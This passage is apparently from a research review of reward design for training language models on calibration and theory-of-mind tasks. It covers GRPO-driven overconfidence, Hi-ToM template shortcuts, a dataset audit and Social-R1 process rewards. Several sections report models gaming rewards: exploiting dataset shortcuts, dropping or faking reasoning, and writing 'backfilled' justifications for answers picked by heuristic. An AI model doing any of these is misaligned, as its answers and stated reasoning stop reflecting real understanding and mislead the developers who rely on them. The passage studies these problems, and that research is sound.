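Scoring against a single person's answer also makes the reward noisy. In 60 cases out of 100 the person is annoyed, and the overconfident report then scores better than the honest one, with a loss of less than 0.001 compared with 0.26. The honest report has the lower average loss only because it scores better in the other 40 cases. It would take about 27 people's answers for its average advantage to reach twice the standard error.

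Noise of this kind should cancel out over many examples, but GRPO can turn it into a bias. Suppose the question is whether a person is annoyed, and the chance that they are is 60%. The reward is the negative squared error of one stated probability, based on the usual form of the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. Four of eight responses say 60% and four say 90%. The 60% forecasts score −0.16 if the person is annoyed and −0.36 if not, while the 90% forecasts score −0.01 and −0.81. The honest forecast of 60% scores better on average, at −0.24 against −0.33. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the better four always get an advantage of +1 and the worse four −1, however large the gap between their scores. Since the 90% forecasts score better six times out of ten, their average advantage is +0.2, and training reinforces them.

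Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in practice. They rewarded a toy model with the log score on questions whose true probabilities they knew. Under standard GRPO, it learned to state the highest or lowest probability available. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When a real language model predicted the results of gene experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost identical either way, so a developer who counted only right answers would have missed the problem. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, saw a similar drift towards 0% and 100% when they used Brier rewards on real-world events.

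### Adding a calibration term to a correctness reward

Many tasks still require the policy to commit to one answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have it give an answer and a confidence $q$, and reward both:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. On Owen's question, "annoyed" at 60% earns 0.36, "indifferent" at 30% earns 0.09 and "pleased" at 10% earns 0.01. The policy does best by picking the most likely answer and being honest about its chances.

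The reward needs the correctness term because, with the calibration term alone, a policy could avoid any loss by giving an absurd answer, such as "seasick", with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the log score would favor the absurd answer again, even with the correctness term, because "annoyed" at 60% would receive 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while "seasick" at 0% would receive 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any bounded proper score, suitably scaled.

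Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short passages, some with the key paragraphs removed. When rewarded only for correctness, the model answered 63.0% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, about what near-certainty on every answer would produce. Adding a calibration term to the reward reduced the error to 0.03, with accuracy at 62.1%. On six datasets the model hadn't trained on, the calibration term reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. The experiments did not test social understanding.

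On social questions, a policy's confidence can refer to the majority's answer or to the share of people who would give that answer. Suppose 60 of 100 people would be annoyed, and the stored answer is the majority's, "annoyed". A policy that says "annoyed, 100%" is then perfectly calibrated, but it has learned only the probability that most people would be annoyed, and nothing about the 40 who wouldn't. Ni and colleagues make the same point with a 60–40 split, and treat calibration and predicting disagreement as separate abilities. To train a policy to predict disagreement, the developer has to score it against individual people's answers or against the proportions.

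Even then, a single answer with a confidence doesn't show how the other 40 divide. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, trains the model to list several answers with a confidence for each. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be acceptable, coverage of correct diagnoses was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for repeated sampling from a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. However, the first diagnosis on the list was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer.

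### Stating probabilities and sampling answers

A policy can express a 60–30–10 split in two ways. It can write the three numbers in one response, or it can answer "annoyed" in about 60% of its responses, "indifferent" in 30% and "pleased" in 10%. An adviser who wants to warn Owen's colleagues about Ruth's phrasing needs the numbers, while simulating survey respondents or characters requires the varied answers. Training a policy to do one doesn't guarantee that it will do the other, since it may state the split correctly and still say "annoyed" every time it speaks as a person.

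Ni and colleagues compared stated probabilities with repeated sampling in 120 matched settings. In 95% of them, stated probabilities better tracked which items people disagreed about, while sampling was usually better at finding the majority label. But the comparison is biased towards stated probabilities, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would have given the same answer all ten times, even on items people disagreed about.

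To keep sampled answers varied, the reward for an answer has to fall as it becomes too common. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that chooses among fixed options, scores a sampled option 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, then subtracts the probability the model had assigned to it. When the model's probabilities match the human proportions, every answer to Owen's question has an average reward of zero, so training does not push the model away from those proportions. If the model instead gives "annoyed" a probability of 0.98 and "indifferent" and "pleased" 0.01 each, their average rewards are −0.38, +0.29 and +0.09, and training restores the minority answers. On average, these updates follow the gradient of the Brier score. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the correct option is already known, a developer can apply a proper score directly to the model's probabilities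 and avoid the noise of sampling. Researchers can also apply the log score to whole utterances, using the probability a model gives to a person's actual words.

This is harder when a model reasons before answering, because many chains of reasoning can end in "annoyed" and it isn't feasible to add up all their probabilities. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, estimate the total by keeping a running count of the policy's answers to each question for each demographic group. The reward for an answer is the share of people in the group who gave it, minus the share of the policy's answers that were the same, plus 1 if it matches the individual respondent's answer. Compared with the matching reward alone, this cut the distance between the model's answers and people's by 34.5% on US opinion surveys, and by 14.6% on new questions,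 with little change in accuracy.

The two parts of this reward favour different distributions of answers. With Ma and colleagues' equal weights, and ignoring GRPO's normalisation, answers to Owen's question would settle at 80% "annoyed", 20% "indifferent" and 0% "pleased". This may partly explain why the distance didn't shrink further.

### Samples and base rates

A proper score trains the policy to match whoever supplied the answers. Suppose that 80 of the 100 people come from a community where 70% would be annoyed by Ruth's remark, and 20 from one where 20% would be. Together they still give 60%. If the two communities are equally large in the population the policy will serve, the right figure is 45%, but the score will keep pushing the policy towards 60%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They trained on raw counts from a survey panel, without weighting them to represent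 the US population.

The score also gives a lot of credit for knowing what people in general would do. Suppose a remark would annoy 95 people in 100. On the yes-or-no Brier score, a policy that always predicts a 50% chance of annoyance has a loss of 0.25, and one that predicts 95% for everybody has a loss of about 0.05, so learning the base rate reduces the loss by about 0.20. Learning to pick out the five exceptions, which requires some understanding of individuals, can reduce it by at most another 0.05. A proper score does reward that understanding, but the reward is small and can be hard to distinguish from noise.

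A score that compares whole distributions may give a policy almost no credit for knowing how groups differ. Ma and colleagues included a baseline that ignores who the respondent is and always predicts the overall proportions for the question. Its average distance from the groups' real answers was 0.007, compared with 0.068 for their own method. Yet its predictions had no correlation with how groups differ from the overall pattern, while their method's predictions had a correlation of 0.33. Training a model only to fit the distributions brought its distance to 0.0075, close to the baseline's, but reduced its correlation from 0.22 to 0.08.

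The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of probabilistic forecasting as sharpness subject to calibration. A forecast of 60% for everyone can be perfectly calibrated, but it isn't sharp, because it doesn't separate the people who would be annoyed from those who wouldn't. Developers can check for this problem by reporting how much a policy improves on the base rate, or by measuring group differences as Ma and colleagues do. But a group's proportions are still a base rate for a smaller population. Two men of Owen's age, education and politics may react differently to Ruth, so the policy needs evidence about each man to predict which of them would be annoyed.

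## Rewards for right answers about mental states

When a story settles what someone believes, as the Sally-Anne story does, a question about that belief has one right answer, so the developer can go back to a reward of 1 or 0. The policy reads the story and a question, then writes its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program compares that answer with the stored one, and a small extra reward for using the tags ensures the program can find it. This is an answer-key reward, the simplest kind of social reward. Three groups of researchers tried it in 2025 and 2026 and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about whether it works.

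### The stories

Much of the dispute concerns Hi-ToM, a set of stories that *HI-TOM* (2023) introduced to test beliefs about beliefs. A script generates all the stories from templates. Five characters enter a room, some of them move an object from one container to another, and they leave one at a time. A zeroth-order question asks where the object is, a first-order question asks where Ella thinks it is, and a second-order question asks where Mila thinks Ella thinks it is, and so on up to fourth order. Each question has 15 options, so guessing gets about 6.7% right, according to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which still uses the benchmark.

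Three other datasets are designed to be less predictable. For ExploreToM, a search program looks for sequences of actions that are hard for a language model to follow, and another model can then turn them into fuller prose. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave, so anyone who steps out misses what the others say. OpenToM has longer stories, written by a language model, about characters who like or dislike a particular object. Its questions cover where the characters think the object is and how one character feels about what another did with it.

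### Higher scores and shorter reasoning

*TOM-RL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025) trained five models from the open Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 questions. Of these, 2,000 came from Hi-ToM's script and 1,200 from ExploreToM. The training set excluded all fourth-order questions. A right answer between the correct tags earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 1, and a response without the tags lost 3. The exact amounts matter little, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Once every response uses the tags, the format reward no longer affects training.

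| Model | Hi-ToM, before | Hi-ToM, after | Fourth order, before | Fourth order, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.3% | 70.8% | 23.8% | 85.8% |
| 1.5B | 40.7% | 79.2% | 25.2% | 89.3% |
| 3B | 39.2% | 81.2% | 27.5% | 88.2% |
| 7B | 52.2% | 83.3% | 28.8% | 82.8% |
| 7B, long-text variant | 40.7% | 84.5% | 17.8% | 94.5% |

GPT-4o, a far larger model without this training, scored 69.0% on Hi-ToM and 46.2% on the fourth-order questions. The best 7B model scored higher after 800 training steps, which took about 12 hours on four processors.

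The models' responses were less impressive than their accuracy. Those of the 1.5B model became 88.4% shorter as its accuracy nearly doubled. Lu and colleagues print one example in which the 0.5B model, instead of reasoning, copied the words "reasoning process here" from its instructions and then correctly answered a fourth-order question. The reward favours reasoning only if it makes the right answer more likely, so training doesn't push a model to reason when it can find the answer another way.

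The long-text 7B model kept writing out its reasoning, and there is some evidence that the reasoning was useful. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8% when the researchers gave it this reasoning along with the question, and was still 77.3% when they removed the concluding statement. But in the example they print, the innermost character's belief about where the object is appears several times well before the conclusion, so removing the conclusion doesn't always remove the answer. When GPT-4.1 graded the reasoning for coherence and accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.826 out of 1 and the trained model 0.717, although DeepSeek-V3 answered only 58.7% of the questions correctly and the trained model 94.5%.

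The May revision of the paper, retitled *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, added a comparison with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct answers. On Hi-ToM, supervised fine-tuning took the plain 7B model to 87.3%, compared with 83.3% for reinforcement learning, and the 0.5B model to 81.0%, compared with 70.8%. Lu and colleagues now suggested that script-written datasets might contain patterns a model can exploit without tracking anyone's beliefs. One clear advantage of reinforcement learning was that it left the long-text model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, almost unchanged (91.1% before, 90.8% after), while supervised fine-tuning brought scores close to zero.

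### Accuracy that rises with difficulty

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, examined whether the gains carry over to other tests. They trained seven copies of the 7B Qwen model, one for each combination of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, with 900 questions from each dataset. The reward was 0.1 for the correct format and 1 for the correct answer. They included some factual questions and true beliefs because a model could otherwise score well by answering as if every belief were false.

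Training on a single dataset raised the model's accuracy on that dataset from 44.4% to 82.9% for Hi-ToM, from 57.5% to 85.1% for ExploreToM and from 27.0% to 91.5% for FANToM, compared with the untrained model reasoning step by step. The FANToM gain may overstate how much the method helped. FANToM's questions had two options here, so random guessing would get half of them right. The untrained model scored well below that, probably because it was choosing the answer of someone who had heard the whole conversation, and it could have gained a lot just by reversing that preference.

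None of the seven models clearly improved on OpenToM, which was not in their training data. They scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. With about 600 test questions, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Changing the question format also erased the gains. The model trained only on FANToM scored 91.5% on FANToM's two-option questions but 40.9% when asked to list which characters knew something, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%. Training on ExploreToM alone lowered accuracy on FANToM from 27.0% to 14.5%.

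The strangest result came from Hi-ToM, where Sarangi and Salam also trained models on particular orders of question:

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

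Each extra layer of belief should make a question harder, and for the untrained model it mostly did. But the model trained on the first three orders did best on the fourth, which it had never seen. Lu and colleagues' best model had shown a similar pattern, scoring 84.5% overall and 94.5% on unseen fourth-order questions, which they presented as generalisation. Sarangi and Salam concluded instead that their own model was exploiting some regularity in the templates that was stronger in higher-order questions, though they didn't identify it.

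In the version published a year later, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), Sarangi and Salam softened the claim that nothing transfers. They reported some gains on unfamiliar tests, but these gains appeared unpredictably during training and didn't extend to other unfamiliar tests.

### The shortcut audit

Zhong, Lai and colleagues reported the regularity in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). A model they trained on Hi-ToM showed the same inversion, scoring over 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but 89.5% on the first two orders. They checked the questions by hand and noticed that the answer was nearly always where the object was when the "outermost agent" left the room. A program that follows this rule scores 95% on Hi-ToM overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions.

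They then audited eight datasets for shortcuts of this kind:

1. Draw a small sample of questions, balanced across question types, orders and answers.
2. Ask a language model to propose rules that might give the answer without any reasoning about minds, such as "choose the last container mentioned".
3. Write each rule as a short fixed program and run it on questions outside the sample.
4. Flag the dataset if any rule beats the baseline by at least 20 percentage points and the difference is statistically significant. The baseline is random guessing or always giving the most common answer, whichever scores higher.
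5. Separately, measure how much surface features, such as the length of an option or its overlap with the story, reveal about which option is correct. Flag the dataset if the average is 0.15 or more.

The last step measures $I(Z;Y)/H(Y)$, where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about whether an option is correct and $I(Z;Y)$ is how much knowing the feature $Z$ reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if $Z$ provides no information about whether the option is correct and 1 if $Z$ fully determines it. The researchers repeated the search for rules three times, and a dataset failed if either kind of test flagged it.

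OpenToM passed, as did ToMATO and two datasets with video, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. The other four failed:

| Dataset | Rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the "outermost agent" left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | If asked for a room, name the only or most prominent one; if asked for a container, name the last one mentioned | 87% |
| ToMi | If the question says "really" or "now", name the last container; if it says "beginning", name the first | 75% |
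| FANToM | If asked whether someone knows something, say yes if the excerpt mentions them; reject any option containing "does not provide" | 86% of the questions the rules cover |

One of the milder failures involves the ToMi question "Where is the apple really?", which is about the apple, not anyone's mind. A rule that names the last place somebody put the apple answers it correctly. But such questions still matter in training, because answering them correctly earns the same reward as answering the others, and a policy can collect that reward without learning anything about beliefs.

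### One story and a variant

A Hi-ToM story that Lu and colleagues print shows how the rule works. Ella, Mila, Benjamin, Gracie and William are in a TV room with a tomato in a red envelope, and they leave in this order:

| Person | Before leaving | Tomato's location on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Ella | Does nothing | Red envelope |
| Mila | Moves the tomato | Blue bathtub |
| Benjamin | Does nothing | Blue bathtub |
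| Gracie | Moves the tomato | Red bucket |
| William | Moves the tomato | Red envelope |

Later they all meet in a waiting room, where Benjamin privately tells Ella that the tomato is in the blue bathtub. Where does Gracie think William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is?

Ella left when the tomato was in the red envelope. Benjamin was still in the room, so he knows where she last saw it. William and Gracie were also there, and they know that Benjamin knows. Gracie didn't hear what Benjamin later told Ella, so Gracie's answer is still the red envelope.

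The rule reaches the same answer faster. Of the four people in the question, Ella left first, and the tomato was in the red envelope when she left, so that is the answer.

This assumes that "outermost agent", which Zhong and colleagues do not define, means whichever of the people named left first. Gracie fits the term better grammatically, since her thought contains all the others, but the tomato was in the red bucket when she left, and the red bucket is the wrong answer. The first-to-leave reading gives the stored answer both here and in the other Hi-ToM example that Lu and colleagues print.

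If Gracie leaves before William, she can't know what he sees afterwards, so she assumes he believes what she last saw. If she leaves after him, she knows what he last saw. Either way, the earlier departure determines the answer, and the same argument applies to each further layer. The rule is therefore a valid summary of the reasoning as long as everyone sees everything until they leave, which Hi-ToM's instructions tell the reader to assume. But a policy can learn the rule from the rewards without learning the reasoning, and will then have no way to detect when the rule stops being valid.

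Suppose Mila moves the tomato to the bathtub while Ella is still in the room, looking for her phone, and the others can all see that Ella hasn't noticed. Ella then leaves, and the rest of the story is unchanged. She still thinks the tomato is in the red envelope, and everyone else knows she does, so the correct answer is still the red envelope. But the rule now gives the blue bathtub, because that is where the tomato was when she left. Hi-ToM's assumption excludes stories like this, so a policy trained on Hi-ToM is never penalised for getting them wrong. Adding this one variant wouldn't expose every shortcut, because a policy that always names the first container mentioned would get both versions right.

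The rule also helps explain why accuracy rose with difficulty. A first-order question names one of the five characters, and a fourth-order question names four. If the names are chosen at random, the first person to leave the room is among them in 20% of first-order questions, 40% of second-order, 60% of third-order and 80% of fourth-order ones. A policy of always answering with the object's location when the first person left, whoever the question names, would therefore be right at least that often. It would also be right whenever the object was in that same place when the first of the named people left. The model that Sarangi and Salam trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8% on the four orders, about what this policy would score. The calculation leaves out longer stories in which people return to the room, but it suggests that this model had learned something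 even cruder than the rule in the audit.

### Training on datasets that passed

Zhong and colleagues first checked that shortcuts do damage in training. They trained the 7B Qwen model on ExploreToM with supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer and allowed no written reasoning. All three methods raised the model's accuracy on ExploreToM from 62.0% to between 94% and 96%, but lowered it on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to about 35%. Language-model judges rated the logical consistency of the model's reasoning on ExploreToM at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 after reinforcement learning.

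They then trained the same model on 2,800 questions from OpenToM and tested it on others from the same dataset:

| Training on OpenToM | First order | Second order | Attitude | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 45.7% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 95.0% | 77.3% | 65% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no reasoning | 92.7% | 79.0% | 36% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 95.0% | 87.7% | 76% | 89.1% |

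Reinforcement learning with reasoning beat supervised training only on the harder questions and tied with it on first-order questions. Without reasoning, reinforcement learning fell behind supervised training almost entirely because of the attitude questions, which ask whether a character feels positive, neutral or negative about something. It scored 36% on these, the same as the untrained model and close to chance. On the location and other belief questions, it did about as well as supervised training. The differences were smaller on ToMATO, where supervised training scored 87.9%, reinforcement learning without reasoning 87.1%, and reinforcement learning with reasoning 90.0%.

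So on these datasets the advantage comes from reinforcement learning and written reasoning together, and it is less clear that reinforcement learning is necessary. The supervised model learned only to produce the answer, because examples of good reasoning are expensive to collect. A model trained on such examples might have done equally well. The reported learning rate for supervised training was also one-twentieth of the rate for reinforcement learning, which may explain part of the gap.

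The most convincing tests of the trained models changed the stories. GPT-5 rewrote OpenToM and ToMATO questions by altering a crucial detail, such as "likes" to "dislikes", so that the correct answer changed. On the rewritten OpenToM questions, the supervised model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 66.0%, while the reinforcement-learning model's fell only from 89.1% to 81.2%. Of the stories whose original version each model answered correctly, the reinforcement-learning model therefore also got the rewritten version right for at least 79%, and the supervised model for at least 59%. Some of the errors came from rewrites that left the answer ambiguous. Moving the OpenToM stories to a hospital, a museum and an airport lowered the supervised model's accuracy by 7.2 points and the other model's by 0.9.

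Zhong and colleagues also trained models on first-order questions alone and tested them on second-order ones. On OpenToM, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 74.3%, the supervised model 65.3%, and the untrained model 45.7%. Accuracy on the unseen, harder questions was about 20 points lower than on first-order questions, the opposite of the pattern on Hi-ToM.

Transfer to other datasets was weaker. The untrained model scored 67.5% on ToMATO and 62.0% on ExploreToM. Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised these scores to 70.4% and 71.0%, while supervised training lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8% and raised the ExploreToM score only to 63.5%. But ExploreToM had failed the audit, and a model could gain 9 points there by learning one of its shortcuts. The only gain on a different dataset that had passed the audit was therefore 2.9 points on ToMATO, compared with 42.7 points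 on OpenToM itself.

A dataset can pass the audit and still contain shortcuts, because passing means only that a language model, prompted three times, didn't produce a rule that worked well enough. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some. The rewritten stories offer some protection, since a shortcut that ignored the crucial detail would have given the old answer.

### How far the studies disagree

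The results seem to conflict most on OpenToM, but only Zhong and colleagues trained on it. They raised accuracy from 46.4% to 89.1%, while Sarangi and Salam found no improvement. The 89.1% is best compared with the 82.9% that Sarangi and Salam got on Hi-ToM after training on it. Sarangi and Salam's flat OpenToM scores are best compared with the 2.9-point gain that Zhong and colleagues got on ToMATO, which they had not trained on. These two results are close enough that the difference might be due to chance or to one group's cleaner training data.

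Small differences are hard to interpret because the groups report different scores for the same untrained model. On Hi-ToM, the 7B Qwen model scored 52.2% in tests by Lu and colleagues, 43.6% in tests by Zhong and colleagues, and 40.6% or 44.4% in tests by Sarangi and Salam, depending on the prompt. The choice of prompts and test questions can change a score by more than most of the transfer gains.

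Lu and colleagues found that supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. Zhong and colleagues found the same on ExploreToM, but reinforcement learning did better on the datasets that passed their audit. A good explanation for the disagreement is that if a dataset's answers follow a simple rule, a model can learn the rule by imitating the answers, and writing out the reasoning adds little.

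The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call the result. Lu and colleagues originally described their models as generalising to new datasets, and the models did improve on ToMi, from 54.9% to 81.1% for the long-text model. But ToMi also consists of template stories in the Sally-Anne style, and all the social datasets Lu and colleagues tested on later failed the audit. Together, the three studies suggest that answer-key rewards can make a small model good at the kind of question it trains on, including, on clean data, altered stories and one further layer of belief. They give little evidence that the skill extends to other kinds of social questions.

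Better training data might change that. In *ToM-Synth*, Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to using tests as training material. They instead built 27,648 training questions from 6,912 combinations of social elements, and report that reinforcement learning on these questions consistently improved models from several families on tests of theory of mind, emotional intelligence and social common sense. They also report gains in maths, science and logic. If other groups can reproduce them on audited tests, these results would be much stronger evidence of transfer than a gain of a few points on ToMATO.

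### From small models to frontier models

The three groups whose results conflict all used Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters. Some of their findings should hold for models of any size. Hi-ToM's shortcut is in the dataset itself, so a frontier model trained on it could earn nearly all the reward by following the rule. A larger model might find such rules sooner, since Zhong and colleagues used a strong language model to look for them.

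The loss of written reasoning was severe in the models with up to 3 billion parameters, but the long-text 7B model kept its responses at a stable length. Because the loss weakened between 3 and 7 billion parameters, we can infer little from it about models many times larger, which have also had extensive training in reasoning. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards were consistently less sensitive to changes in how a theory-of-mind question was worded. Frontier models may therefore already have some of the robustness that the small models had to learn from social questions.

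Frontier models also have less to learn from easy questions. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) reported that GPT-4 had reached human level on questions from second to sixth order, although its accuracy on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions had been close to zero. When a policy gets nearly every answer right, most groups contain no wrong responses and so provide no training signal for GRPO. To train a frontier model this way, a developer needs questions that the model often gets wrong, with reliable answers and no shortcut. Deeper nesting could make questions harder, but Zhong and colleagues found no dataset beyond second order that was free of heavy shortcuts.

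## Rewards for the reasoning behind a social answer

Suppose a model must decide whether Ruth's "Fine, do it your way", said after a twenty-minute argument, means that she agrees (A), is annoyed (B) or doesn't care (C), and the stored answer is B. One response works through the argument, concludes that Ruth still wants her own layout, and picks B. Another picks B because people who say "fine" in stories are usually annoyed, then adds a few sentences about Ruth to justify the choice. A reward that checks only the answer gives both responses 1. Wu and colleagues call the second approach "answer-driven backfilling". A process reward discourages it by scoring the reasoning as well as the answer.

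Good reasoning can also develop without a reward for it. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7B model with rewards only for its answers and format. They then removed the final answers from its reasoning and gave the rest to the untrained model along with the questions. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7% on OpenToM and from 67.5% to 82.0% on ToMATO. As in Lu and colleagues' similar test, the remaining reasoning may still have revealed the answers, but it clearly contained useful information. In about 15% of the trained model's errors, the reasoning was sound. If that share holds for OpenToM, where the model got 10.9% of questions wrong, an answer-key reward would penalise sound reasoning on fewer than 2% of questions. Backfilling is a bigger worry when a model can often find the answer without understanding the story.

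### ToMBench-Hard

Wu and colleagues wrote the 800 multiple-choice questions in ToMBench-Hard. The questions cover intentions (243), beliefs (186), emotions (143), knowledge (96), desires (82) and non-literal remarks such as jokes and white lies (50). Many change a familiar test so that the familiar answer is wrong. In one, Mary and Mike find a hammer on top of a transparent box. Mike leaves, and Mary puts the hammer inside. The model must say where Mary will think Mike believes the hammer is when he returns. The stored answer is "in the box", presumably because Mike can see it there.

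DeepSeek-R1 answered 61% of the questions correctly, OpenAI's o3 59% and GPT-5 56%, although all three scored 87% or 88% on Lu and colleagues' template-based questions. The paper gives two human scores, 89% in its tables and 87% in its text. The 89% is an unweighted average over the six abilities. Weighting each ability by its number of questions gives 88%, so the 87% is probably a mistake. By any of these figures, people scored at least 26 points higher than the best of these 2025 models.

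Errors in the answer key may account for some of the gap. In one question, Isabella loves rainforests, her mother prefers museums, and Isabella invites Ethan on a trip. The story doesn't mention Ethan's tastes, yet the answer marked correct is a museum tour. DeepSeek-R1 chose a rainforest trek, which seems at least as reasonable.

### Stages and scores

Wu and colleagues used 700 of the questions to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and kept 100 for testing. Their method, Social-R1, rewards reasoning that follows four stages of "social information processing". For Ruth, the stages might look like this:

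1. Encoding cues: Ruth has argued for twenty minutes, then gives way abruptly.
2. Interpreting cues: she hasn't changed her mind, and she resents having to give in.
3. Clarifying goals: she wants the argument to end.
4. Generating a response: she is annoyed, so the answer is B.

GPT-4o assigns the structure score, from 0 to 1. It receives the story, the question and the reasoning, and is told to judge the logical flow and ignore whether the answer is correct. It lowers the score if the response skips or repeats stages, mentions the options too early, or works backwards from an answer.

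The content score comes from a 4B reward model, which estimates whether each stage is faithful to the story. To build its training data, Wu and colleagues had o3 write reference reasoning for each question and GPT-5 compare sampled reasoning with the reference. GPT-5 could give at most 0.2 to reasoning that got important cues wrong, and at most 0.5 to reasoning that misread the characters' minds. Wu and colleagues turned these ratings into 20,000 pairs of better and worse reasoning.

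A program computes the length score by multiplying a penalty for repetition by a penalty for reasoning that is too short or too long:

$$R_{\text{len}} = R_{\text{rep}}(\rho)\cdot \sigma\!\left(\frac{L-400}{50}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{2500-L}{50}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of repeated phrases, $L$ is the length of the reasoning, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $R_{\text{rep}}$ is 1 when $\rho$ is at most 0.1, and $e^{-8(\rho-0.1)}$ above that. A response of length 1,000 with little repetition keeps almost all of its reward, while one of length 300 keeps only 12%.

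### The total reward

The complete formula is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{fmt}}\cdot\big(w_o R_{\text{out}} + \tau\,(w_{\text{struct}}R_{\text{struct}} + w_{\text{content}}R_{\text{content}})\big)\cdot R_{\text{len}}$$

$R_{\text{fmt}}$ checks that the reasoning and the answer are between the required tags. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the answer-key reward, with weight $w_o=2$. The constant $\tau$ sets how much the two reasoning scores count in total. Each reasoning score also has its own weight, $1+\gamma t/T$ at step $t$ of $T$, which starts at 1 and rises during training. Wu and colleagues want the policy to learn to answer correctly before the reward gives more weight to its reasoning.

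They don't give values for $\tau$ or $\gamma$. The table below sets both to 1 and compares two invented responses about Ruth, each with the right format and a good length. One gives the correct answer, "annoyed", and bases it on the word "fine". The other carefully works out that Ruth hasn't changed her mind and wants to stop arguing, but concludes that she doesn't care.

| | Right answer, poor reasoning | Wrong answer, good reasoning |
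|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 0 |
| Structure | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Content | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total at the start | 2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.5 | 0 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 |
| Total at the end | 2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.0 | 0 + 1.8 + 1.4 = 3.2 |

By the end of training, the wrong answer earns more. If $\tau$ were 0.5, the right answer would still earn more, 2.5 compared with 1.6. So the missing constants determine whether good reasoning can make up for a wrong answer.

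The length score can also put the wrong response ahead of the correct one, because it multiplies the whole reward, including the credit for a correct answer. If a fifth of the phrases in the correct response were repetitions, its total at the start would drop from 2.5 to 1.1, below the wrong response's total.

Scoring the reasoning can give GRPO a training signal even when every answer in a group is right, because the reasoning differs. But GRPO also magnifies trivial differences, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Wu and colleagues sampled five responses per question. If four have the same total and one has 0.05 more because GPT-4o scored its reasoning slightly higher, that response gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5, just as if it had been the only correct one.

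### Results and ablations

Wu and colleagues also trained models with each of the three scores removed in turn, and with the answer reward alone. The table shows the models' average accuracy on eight benchmarks, two of which the researchers consider similar to the training data.

| Training reward | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| Answer only | 63.3% | 70.0% |
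| All except length | 67.5% | 70.1% |
| All except structure | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| All except content | 65.2% | 70.2% |
| All | 68.8% | 72.7% |

On the same benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 70.7% and o3 74.5%. For the 8B model, the answer reward added 11 points, and the scores for reasoning and length added about 3. For the 4B model, the answer reward contributed about half of the gain, and the scores for reasoning and length contributed the other half.

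The 8B model's extra 3 points came mainly from two tests. The full reward raised its score from 50.4% to 62.8% on the ToMBench-Hard test questions and from 62.3% to 70.8% on Hi-ToM. On the other six benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.6 points. A one-line rule scores 95% on Hi-ToM, so improvement there is weak evidence of better social reasoning. The ToMBench-Hard test has just 100 questions, and its score gives the seven knowledge questions as much weight as the 39 on intentions. In total, the model answered 68 questions correctly with the full reward and 56 with the answer reward alone, and some of that difference could be luck. The 4B model's gains were more widespread, averaging 3.6 points on the same six benchmarks.

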